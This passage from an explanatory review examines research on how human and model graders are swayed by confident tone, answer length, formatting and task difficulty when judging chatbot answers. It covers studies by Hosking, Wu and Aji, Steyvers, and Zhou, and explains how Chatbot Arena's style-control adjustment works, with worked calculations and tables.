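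The graders' poor impression barely changed their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting. The badly affected criteria were mostly those that take more work to check, since finding a wrong fact requires a search and finding a contradiction requires comparing sentences carefully. Hosking and colleagues suspect that graders form an opinion early and then assume that a bad answer is more likely to contain errors. Here that assumption led them to report errors that weren't there, though it is often reasonable, since a weak model may be both irrelevant and inaccurate.

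### Hidden instructions to sound confident

In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the models' requests without showing them to the graders. Each version used one of four instructions: to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic very well; to be cautious and uncertain; to use complex, technical language; or to use words suitable for a child. A default version had no added instruction. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2, produced 1,500 answers in total. The team expected graders to believe confident statements more readily and to take complex language as a sign of a knowledgeable writer.

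A separate group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers sounded, from 1 to 5. The default answers scored 3.58. The instruction to be assertive raised this only to 3.73, slightly less than the instruction to use complex language did (3.77), while the instruction to be cautious lowered it to 2.83. The experiment therefore mainly compares ordinary confident prose with unusually cautious prose.

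An instruction could also change how many errors an answer actually contained. To estimate this effect, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Recorded by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
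| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

The last column follows from the formula for the recorded error rate. False alarms can only add to that rate, so the crowdworkers' catch rate is at most the recorded rate divided by the actual one, and it is lower if any of the recorded errors were false alarms.

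With no added instruction, crowdworkers recorded about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers found. When the model sounded assertive, the researchers found slightly more errors but the crowdworkers recorded half as many as they had with no added instruction, so the gap widened from 16 to 22 percentage points. For cautious answers, it shrank to about 5 points. The researchers found the fewest errors in this group, and Hosking and colleagues explain that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, recorded more errors in this group than in any other. Their counts would rank the cautious answers as the least accurate and the assertive ones as the most accurate, even though the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The invented example of models A and B shows the same kind of reversal.

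Crowdworkers also missed errors that they could have found without looking anything up, so their reluctance to look things up cannot be the whole explanation. A grader can see whether an answer misrepresents the request just by comparing the two. The researchers found this error in 19.3% of the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found it in 2.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 14.6% and 8.5%. Even repetition was easier to miss in assertive answers, where the researchers found it in 10.5% and the crowdworkers in 1.2%.

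The results for complex language did not support the team's expectation about factual errors. Crowdworkers recorded factual errors at nearly the same rate in complex and simple answers, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. The gap between the two groups was therefore smaller for complex answers than for any other type except the cautious ones. Complex language did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of these answers and the crowdworkers in 3.2%.

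### Assertiveness and perceived quality

Answers that sounded more assertive or more complex also received higher overall scores, with correlations of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity (1 would be a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers seemed more assertive because they were good. The wording of their form makes the second explanation more likely. It asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an answer can be persuasive because it is well argued and correct. Assertive answers also tended to be more complex, so neither correlation isolates one feature.

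The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause, because the team decided which answers received them. The assertive instruction raised the average overall score by only 0.09 points, from the default 3.75 to 3.84. The cautious instruction reduced it to 2.95, but it changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one model, when asked how to make sloe gin, said it knew little about it and described how ordinary gin is made. A user has good reason to score that answer lower, whatever its tone.

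### How firm the figures are

The researchers calculated each rate from a small number of answers. They divided 300 examples among five conditions, which left 60 each, and fewer after refusals were excluded. The published percentages are consistent with 12 faulty answers out of 59 in the default condition, 14 out of 57 with the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 with the cautious one. The difference between 12 and 14 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the assertive instruction made models less accurate. The larger difference between 14 and 6 could also be due to chance.

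The crowdworkers' rates appear to come from a larger set. If each condition had 300 answers, crowdworkers recorded a factual error in about 16 of some 230 cautious answers and about 6 of nearly 300 assertive ones. That difference is much less likely to be due to chance. The drop from about 12 in the default condition to about 6 in the assertive one is less certain. The highest possible catch rates in the table are also approximate, because they combine a rate from the larger set with one from the researchers' sample. The general finding that crowdworkers missed most factual errors doesn't depend on these details, since the gap was large in every condition except the cautious one.

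Using the researchers' own judgements as the reference adds another uncertainty. They knew what they expected to find, and they could not check an answer without seeing how confident it sounded. They may have searched assertive answers more thoroughly, which would exaggerate the effect. If the confident tone reassured them as well, they would have missed errors in those answers, and the real gap would be wider than the one they reported.

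A more serious problem is that the models wrote a new text for every instruction, so the answers in each condition contained different errors. The errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to tone, and the cautious answers were shorter, which gave graders less to check. Hosking and colleagues also found that graders recorded fewer errors in answers rated more assertive, whether or not the model had received an instruction. This finding has the same weakness as the correlation with quality, since accurate answers may sound more assertive. To test the effect of tone alone, a study would have to show graders the same error in different wording.

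### The same errors in different words

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came close to such a test. They started with sound step-by-step explanations, each leading to a verdict on whether the behaviour in a social situation was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can interpret images, wrote these explanations. The team then altered many of them by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also randomly made explanations either more hesitant, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or more confident, with words such as "definitely" and "clear", while keeping the length almost unchanged. Each of 800 American crowdworkers saw a picture, a short description of the situation and an explanation.

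When asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, participants reported one in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording thus still makes people report fewer errors in the same content, but the effect is much smaller than Hosking's table might suggest. The wording hardly changed how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

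However, part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations and, averaged over the three types, about 58% of the altered ones. The overall rates for the three tones are too low to come from altered explanations alone, so they appear to include sound ones. Like the halo effect, a confident tone may lower both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The drop was most pronounced where a necessary step was missing, which suggests at least some of the lost reports were of real errors. Participants found missing steps hard to detect in any case, reporting an error in 39.4% of those explanations, compared with 69.0% of the contradictory ones. Some may have thought the step too obvious to state, or may not have considered an omission a factual or logical error.

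The verdict affected which errors participants reported more than the tone did. Participants reported errors in 27% of the sound explanations when the verdict differed from the accepted answer in the collection of scenarios, compared with 4% when it matched. They also caught more of the real errors when the verdict was wrong, including 82% of the contradictions instead of 55%. As with Hosking's mismatched answers, people who had a reason to dislike the result found more fault with the reasoning behind it.

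The experiment used moral questions with pictures, which few chatbot graders encounter, and each participant judged only one case. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readers respond to tone than of how many errors they miss in a current model's output.

### Plain statements and useful hedges

Most current models sound sure of themselves without being told to. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt, though only 2.1% used openly assertive wording. The models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but tone was still a poor guide to correctness. A reader who compared a random wrong answer with a random right one and picked the less confident as wrong would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

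People can trust a plain statement even more than an emphatic one. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it 66% of the time when an English opening expressed strong certainty, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements still more. On a separate set of exam questions, about 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong. Deciding whether to rely on an answer is a different task from marking its errors, but if graders read plain prose in the same way, the default answers in Hosking's experiment were already benefiting from the effect.

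The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. The same participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedges are common, than in English. Graders' habits in one language may therefore poorly predict how often they catch errors in another.

Hedges can help people find errors if they appear where the errors are. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the right answers added hedges to 36 incorrect turns of an AI partner and to none of the correct ones. People distinguished correct from incorrect turns better than in the version without hedges, and they accepted the correct ones about as often. But when the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, they fell on 29 incorrect and 13 correct turns, and no difference from the version without hedges was statistically significant.

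*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which marking doubtful words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without improving their ability to detect its errors. When the marks were on relations between pieces of information instead, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches of their own.

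## Length, formatting and explanation

Length and layout are easier to study than confident wording because a program can count words, headings and bullet points. Researchers have deliberately varied length, and the operators of a public leaderboard have estimated its effect from many votes.

### Planned errors in long and short answers

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how much graders penalise answers for being wrong and for being short. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each. Six were about 100 words long: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing seriousness, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. The other six followed the same pattern in about 50 words. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and major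 ones were false facts or bad advice. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors it was supposed to make, so Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited it where necessary. They therefore knew in advance which answers were faulty, whereas Hosking and colleagues had to find the errors themselves.

The study compared each version with every other version on each question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 American crowdworkers judged all of them, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials on the task, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also served as graders.

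Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points by winning and gains more by beating a strong opponent. All versions started at 1,000. If two versions have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each cell in the table lists the rating of the 100-word version first, then the rating of the 50-word version.

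| Planned defect | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
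| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Crowdworkers penalised answers more for being short than for containing major factual errors. Halving an answer's length lowered its Elo rating by between 72 and 121 points, while three major factual errors lowered it by 66 points in the long version and 33 in the short one. By the Elo formula, crowdworkers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time.

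The experts would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time. They took 270 points off a long answer for major errors and only 54 for bad grammar, whereas GPT-4 took off more for bad grammar than for major errors. According to the paper's abstract, graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical. That is true of the crowdworkers and partly true of the model graders, but true of the experts only when the factual errors were minor. The experts' ratings are also less certain, because each version appeared in about 33 of their comparisons, compared with 880 for the crowdworkers. By a rough calculation, chance alone could easily move an expert rating by 60 points.

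Some of the major errors were absurd, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. People can doubt this advice without looking it up, so the crowdworkers' tolerance of it suggests that many of them did not read closely. The grading page let them submit a choice after 20 seconds, but most people need more than 40 seconds to read two 100-word answers.

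A hundred words of advice about stress can be more useful than 50, so preferring the longer answer is not in itself a mistake. Wu and Aji therefore also had graders rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Length should not have affected the accuracy ratings, because the short correct answers contained no more factual errors than the long correct ones. Yet crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors at 1030 for accuracy and short correct answers at only 963. Experts rated the short correct answers above the long ones with major errors (1040 against 963), but still much lower than the long correct ones (1180). They also rated the short version as less accurate for every type of defect. The graders judged all three qualities on one form, and an answer's length, or the helpfulness that came with it, seems to have affected their view of its accuracy. This looks like criteria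 collapse, as with Hosking's mismatched answers.

Replacing human graders with models would not have removed the preference for length. Across all comparisons, GPT-4 picked the longer answer 67.9% of the time and Claude-1 66.8%, compared with 57.1% for crowdworkers and 51.9% for experts. These figures include pairs of nearly equal length, which dilute the effect. Both model graders are old, but *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) also found that model graders prioritize style over factuality and safety.

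### Longer explanations and confidence in an answer

A long answer might help graders if it gave them more to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of 301 American participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions ranged from high-school to professional level, so most participants had to judge by the explanation. The team told participants not to look up the answers to the trivia questions.

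Steyvers and colleagues had participants read the models' default explanations in one experiment, and varied the explanations' length and stated certainty in another. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third type had about nine words and contained only the answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". Each type had unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions.

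Participants were most confident in answers with a long explanation, less confident in those with a short one, and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none, a difference that could well be chance. Both figures are low partly because the team assigned sure and unsure wordings regardless of how reliable the answer was, so the wording did not help participants judge whether it was correct.

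If longer explanations make a grader trust every answer more, whether it is right or wrong, the grader will mark fewer correct answers as wrong but also catch fewer errors. The same happens when a confident tone raises the grader's trust.

The models' answer probabilities contained more information about their reliability than their explanations conveyed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Steyvers and colleagues used this as the model's confidence. They used AUC and calibration error to compare it with people's estimates. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. Someone who is 80% sure of answers that are right 55% of the time has a calibration error of 0.25.

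| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

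With default explanations, people were barely better than chance at spotting wrong answers. For the last column, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for which the explanation sounded unsure when the model's confidence was low and sure when it was high. People's judgement was considerably better in these cases, so a few words that accurately conveyed certainty helped them more than a long explanation did. The result somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get the best result from the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 over all the boundaries they tried.

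The calibration errors for default explanations probably overstate how much people overrate these models in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set. Participants who expected the usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The selection does not affect the comparison between long and short explanations, which used the same questions.

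Another weakness of the length comparison is that the models wrote new text for each type of explanation, so the content changed along with the length. In one example about two colliding carts, the long unsure explanation expressed doubt but returned to the right answer, while the short unsure one concluded that a different answer was correct. Participants had good reason to trust the short one less. Such cases may explain part of the difference in confidence, but they can hardly explain why people also trusted short explanations more than no explanation.

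The participants also had little knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they had to answer after seeing the model's answer, and they gave the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. Graders who can check the content may rely less on length.

### Programmers who could run the code

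Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied graders who could check the answers. The researchers first took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers and documentation. They judged that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

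Twelve programmers, most of them students, each had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The researchers gave both answers the same fonts and code formatting. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong.

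The programmers failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. They caught about 61%, much better than Hosking's crowdworkers, who caught at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers. The programmers knew something about the subject, could test the code and had a human answer for comparison, but it is unclear which of these helped most. Overall, they rated the human answers as more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 on a five-point scale, and preferred them in 65.18% of the pairs.

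In the remaining 34.82% of comparisons, the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, and Kabir and colleagues point out that 77.27% of these preferred answers were wrong. This is weak evidence that errors made the answers more attractive, because 62.5% of all ChatGPT's answers in the study were wrong. The programmers judged only 56 pairs, so they preferred ChatGPT about 20 times. If they had chosen among its answers at random, about 12 or 13 of those 20 would have been wrong, and the two or three extra ones could be due to chance. The result does show that the programmers often preferred an answer in spite of its errors.

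In interviews, seven of the twelve programmers said they had believed wrong answers because these were comprehensive, easy to read and seemed insightful. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. People can be wrong about what influenced their judgement, as Nisbett and Wilson's students showed. Kabir and colleagues did not vary the length or style of an answer while keeping its errors the same, so their study can't confirm the programmers' explanation. It does show that graders can miss errors even when they have the means to check an answer.

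### How style control re-ranks the same votes

The largest body of evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, a method that estimates how the models would rank if their answers were equally long and had the same amount of formatting.

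The leaderboard ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Style control adds a term for each of four differences between the two answers:

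P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here z₁ is the difference in length, and z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. Each γ measures how much its corresponding difference affects the vote. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 words against 40 counts as a much larger difference than 500 against 520. It then puts all four differences on a common scale.

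The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, from the same votes as before. It can separate them because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from request to request. If model B beats model A more often when B's answer is much longer, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length rather than to B's strength.

The estimated effects were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56% of the votes, while an answer with one extra unit of lists would win only 51%. Suppose that model B wins 55% of its votes against model A and that its answers are typically one unit longer. A 55% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.20. Subtracting the 0.249 for length puts B's strength about 0.05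 below A's, based on the same votes. The calculation predicts that B would win only 49% of votes if the answers were equally long.

Several models on the actual leaderboard changed places in this way. The table gives their overall ranks in August 2024, when several models shared sixth place.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
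| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in rank, and the Claude models rose. The changes were similar on requests LMSYS classed as hard, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The top model stayed first on both lists, so style does not account for every high rank.

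It is harder to say which feature of style matters most. When LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to have more lists and the estimate then included some of the effect of length. Omitting any other feature can distort the estimates in the same way. In a follow-up, Arena (the site's current name) also adjusted for the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a language model classified. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Style control does not adjust for the number of references, which the Aveiro team suspected had reassured its graders.

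### When length is a merit

People may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, although style control treats length as a distraction. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right. LMSYS itself gives the second example. Because the calculation does not measure the quality of the reasoning, it attributes to length some wins that were due to better reasoning, and it rates a model that habitually reasons at length lower than it should.

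In the example of models A and B, this would change the ranking. If half of the estimated length effect came from better content, the right deduction would be about 0.125 instead of 0.249, and B would still be ahead, with a predicted 52% of votes at equal length. We cannot tell from the votes alone which deduction is right. The bias can also go the other way. If models ramble on requests they cannot answer, long answers will tend to be worse, and the calculation will underestimate how much people like length for its own sake. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis is observational and hoped to run randomised trials.

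Adjusting for tone raises the same difficulty. In Arena's follow-up, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When a user asks for that, an insulting tone is part of what makes the answer good, so the adjustment would take away credit for following the request.

The experiments by Wu and Aji and by Steyvers and colleagues answer this objection for judgements of correctness, but not for preferences in general. A longer answer may deserve a vote for being more useful, but it doesn't deserve a higher accuracy rating than a shorter answer that is equally correct, and lengthening the explanation of a wrong answer doesn't make the answer right. Removing the effect of length may therefore remove some quality if votes stand for overall preference. For someone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of how often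 models are right, the adjustment removes one source of error, but the scores still record preferences because nobody has checked the answers.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena, which was called LMArena until January 2026, does not apply the same style adjustment to every ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its ranking of models that search the web to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

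In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the calculation, after it began to count votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The term for position is easier to defend than the one for length, because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

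Arena also offers an optional ranking for text and web search that combines votes with a factuality score based on a random sample of comparisons. In its announcement, Arena concedes that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because checking claims by hand is slow and laborious. The new ranking addresses a problem that style control can't solve, since a short, plainly formatted answer can also be wrong.

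Factuality counts for 25% of the combined ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains why it doesn't count for more: an informative answer that is 90% true may help a user more than a brief one that is entirely true. That depends on whether the user can tell which claims are false. If a 90% true answer makes 50 claims, five of them are false. Steyvers's participants were no better at recognising wrong answers when they had more to read.

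## What happens as tasks get harder and longer

When a task is harder to check, graders might miss more errors, disagree more often, or give more weight to surface cues. These effects don't have to occur together. For example, three graders who overlook the same wrong date will still agree with one another. If graders run out of time and guess, they will disagree and miss errors without favouring fluent answers.

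Each effect also requires a different kind of study. Researchers need a reference judgement to count missed errors, and at least two graders per answer to measure disagreement. To show that surface cues gain weight as tasks get harder, they have to vary a cue in both easy and hard tasks and compare its effect. The Aveiro team's claim about density concerns this last effect, the hardest of the three to test.

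### Hard questions and accepted wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how often people accept a model's wrong answers to easy and hard questions. To compare difficulty across five kinds of question, they used a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. For most kinds, they surveyed people to find a measurable property that matched how hard people expected a question to be, and converted that property to the scale. For science questions, they converted existing human ratings.

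| Kind of question | Measure of difficulty | Example and its difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 (35) |
| Solving an anagram | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | Within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Multiple-choice science | Human ratings of difficulty | What happens when light shines through a diamond (37) |
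| Rearranging or reformatting information | Length of the text and how much it has to change | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) |

In a second survey, participants marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model refused or gave no real answer), or chose "unsure". Most participants were not experts in the subjects.

Participants often marked wrong answers as correct. The paper plots how often they did so at each level of difficulty, and an Engadget report, *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, gives a typical range of 10% to 40% of the wrong answers. Participants probably caught fewer than the remaining 60% to 90%, because the remainder includes any wrong answers they marked "unsure" or avoidant.

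Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe range of difficulty, in which models rarely made mistakes and people rarely accepted the mistakes that remained. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and they explain that answers to both are generally easy to check. Their scale measures how hard a question is to answer, which can differ from how hard it is for a grader to check the answer. A long anagram may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. Someone who does not know the largest city near a small town, however, has little basis for judging a proposed name.

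The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers. Suppose that 20% of the answers to easy questions and 60% of the answers to hard ones are wrong. Graders who reject 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, whatever the difficulty, would reject 22% of the answers to easy questions and 46% of the answers to hard ones. If graders reject 22% in both cases, at least one of those two rates must be lower for hard questions. If they still reject 10% of correct answers, they must be rejecting only 30% of wrong ones. Participants may also have chosen "unsure" for some hard questions instead of rejecting the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people recognise hard questions but do not become suspicious enough of the answers.

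Even if graders catch the same share of errors at every level of difficulty, an evaluation with harder questions will miss more errors, because models get more of those questions wrong. In the example, graders who accept 30% of wrong answers would let through 6 per 100 easy questions and 18 per 100 hard ones.

The study measured missed errors but did not test whether surface cues caused graders to miss them. It also could not separate a question's difficulty from the kind of mistake a model makes on it. For example, a wrong digit in the middle of a 50-digit sum is harder to see than one in a two-digit sum. A better comparison would use equally noticeable errors at each level of difficulty, but this is hard to arrange across five subjects.

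Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4 in two versions from 2023, so the results for the models themselves are dated. They left out models that used external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Within the families they tested, newer models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. This matters for grading because anyone can see that a model has declined to answer, but graders have to check a plausible answer to find out that it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't establish error rates.

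Language models acting as graders respond to difficulty differently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that model graders rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. The model graders often worked out their own answer for comparison, and when that answer was wrong, a correct solution looked wrong to them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions involved such a mistake. So when graders can't check an answer to a hard problem, they may reject more correct answers if they trust their own faulty solutions, or accept more wrong ones if they give the model the benefit of the doubt.

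### Checking short facts, lists and summaries

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 Americans to check information that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The team had a model write these wrong answers, then edited them to match the format and level of detail of the right ones, so participants couldn't spot the errors from style alone.

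Some answers were short facts, such as where a study had taken place, and others were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding. Participants were less accurate and less confident on the lists and summaries. The examples help explain why. A reader can reject "Alberta, Canada" after seeing that the study took place in Scotland, but one of the false summaries named the right method and animal and got the results wrong. Irons and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. It does not separate the components of density, since lists and summaries are longer, make more claims and may be harder to understand.

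The lower accuracy could come from missed errors, false alarms or both. The paper doesn't report these separately for short and complex answers, but the acceptance rates show whether participants tended to accept or reject answers. One group could check answers against the whole article. Another had only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and another had only a language model's explanation.

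For all answers together, the catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* can be calculated from the published figures. With 30% of the answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3s

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − s)

Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.3(2*s* − 1), which gives the catch rate. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

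| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly among the three groups, yet participants with the model's explanation missed well over half of the errors. Their accuracy stayed high because most answers were sound and they rarely rejected a sound one.

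The kind of help participants received made little difference for short facts. For lists and summaries, which were more complex, participants given the model's explanation accepted more answers than the other groups. This made them more prone to miss errors, and they were less accurate than participants given the whole article. Participants given three paragraphs accepted fewer answers than those given the whole article and were more prone to reject correct ones, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm.

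This is close to the Aveiro claim, since plausible text influenced participants more when the answers were more complex. But it is not good evidence that graders neglected to check, because participants in this group could not open the article. The team also told them that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or incorrect, but had actually asked the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway. If it did so more often for short facts than for summaries, the explanations for the short facts were simply more helpful.

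### More claims with the same number of checks

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) varied only the number of claims, using simulated audits instead of human graders. The simulation checked a fixed number of claims in each document and passed the document if it found no false ones. It then lengthened the documents by adding true claims, keeping the number of false ones the same.

If the claims to be checked are chosen at random and every check is perfect, the probability of missing all the false ones follows from a simple count. A document has *n* claims, *k* of them false, and the grader checks *c*. Writing C(*n*, *c*) for the number of ways to choose *c* claims out of *n*:

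P(no false claim found) = C(n − k, c) / C(n, c)

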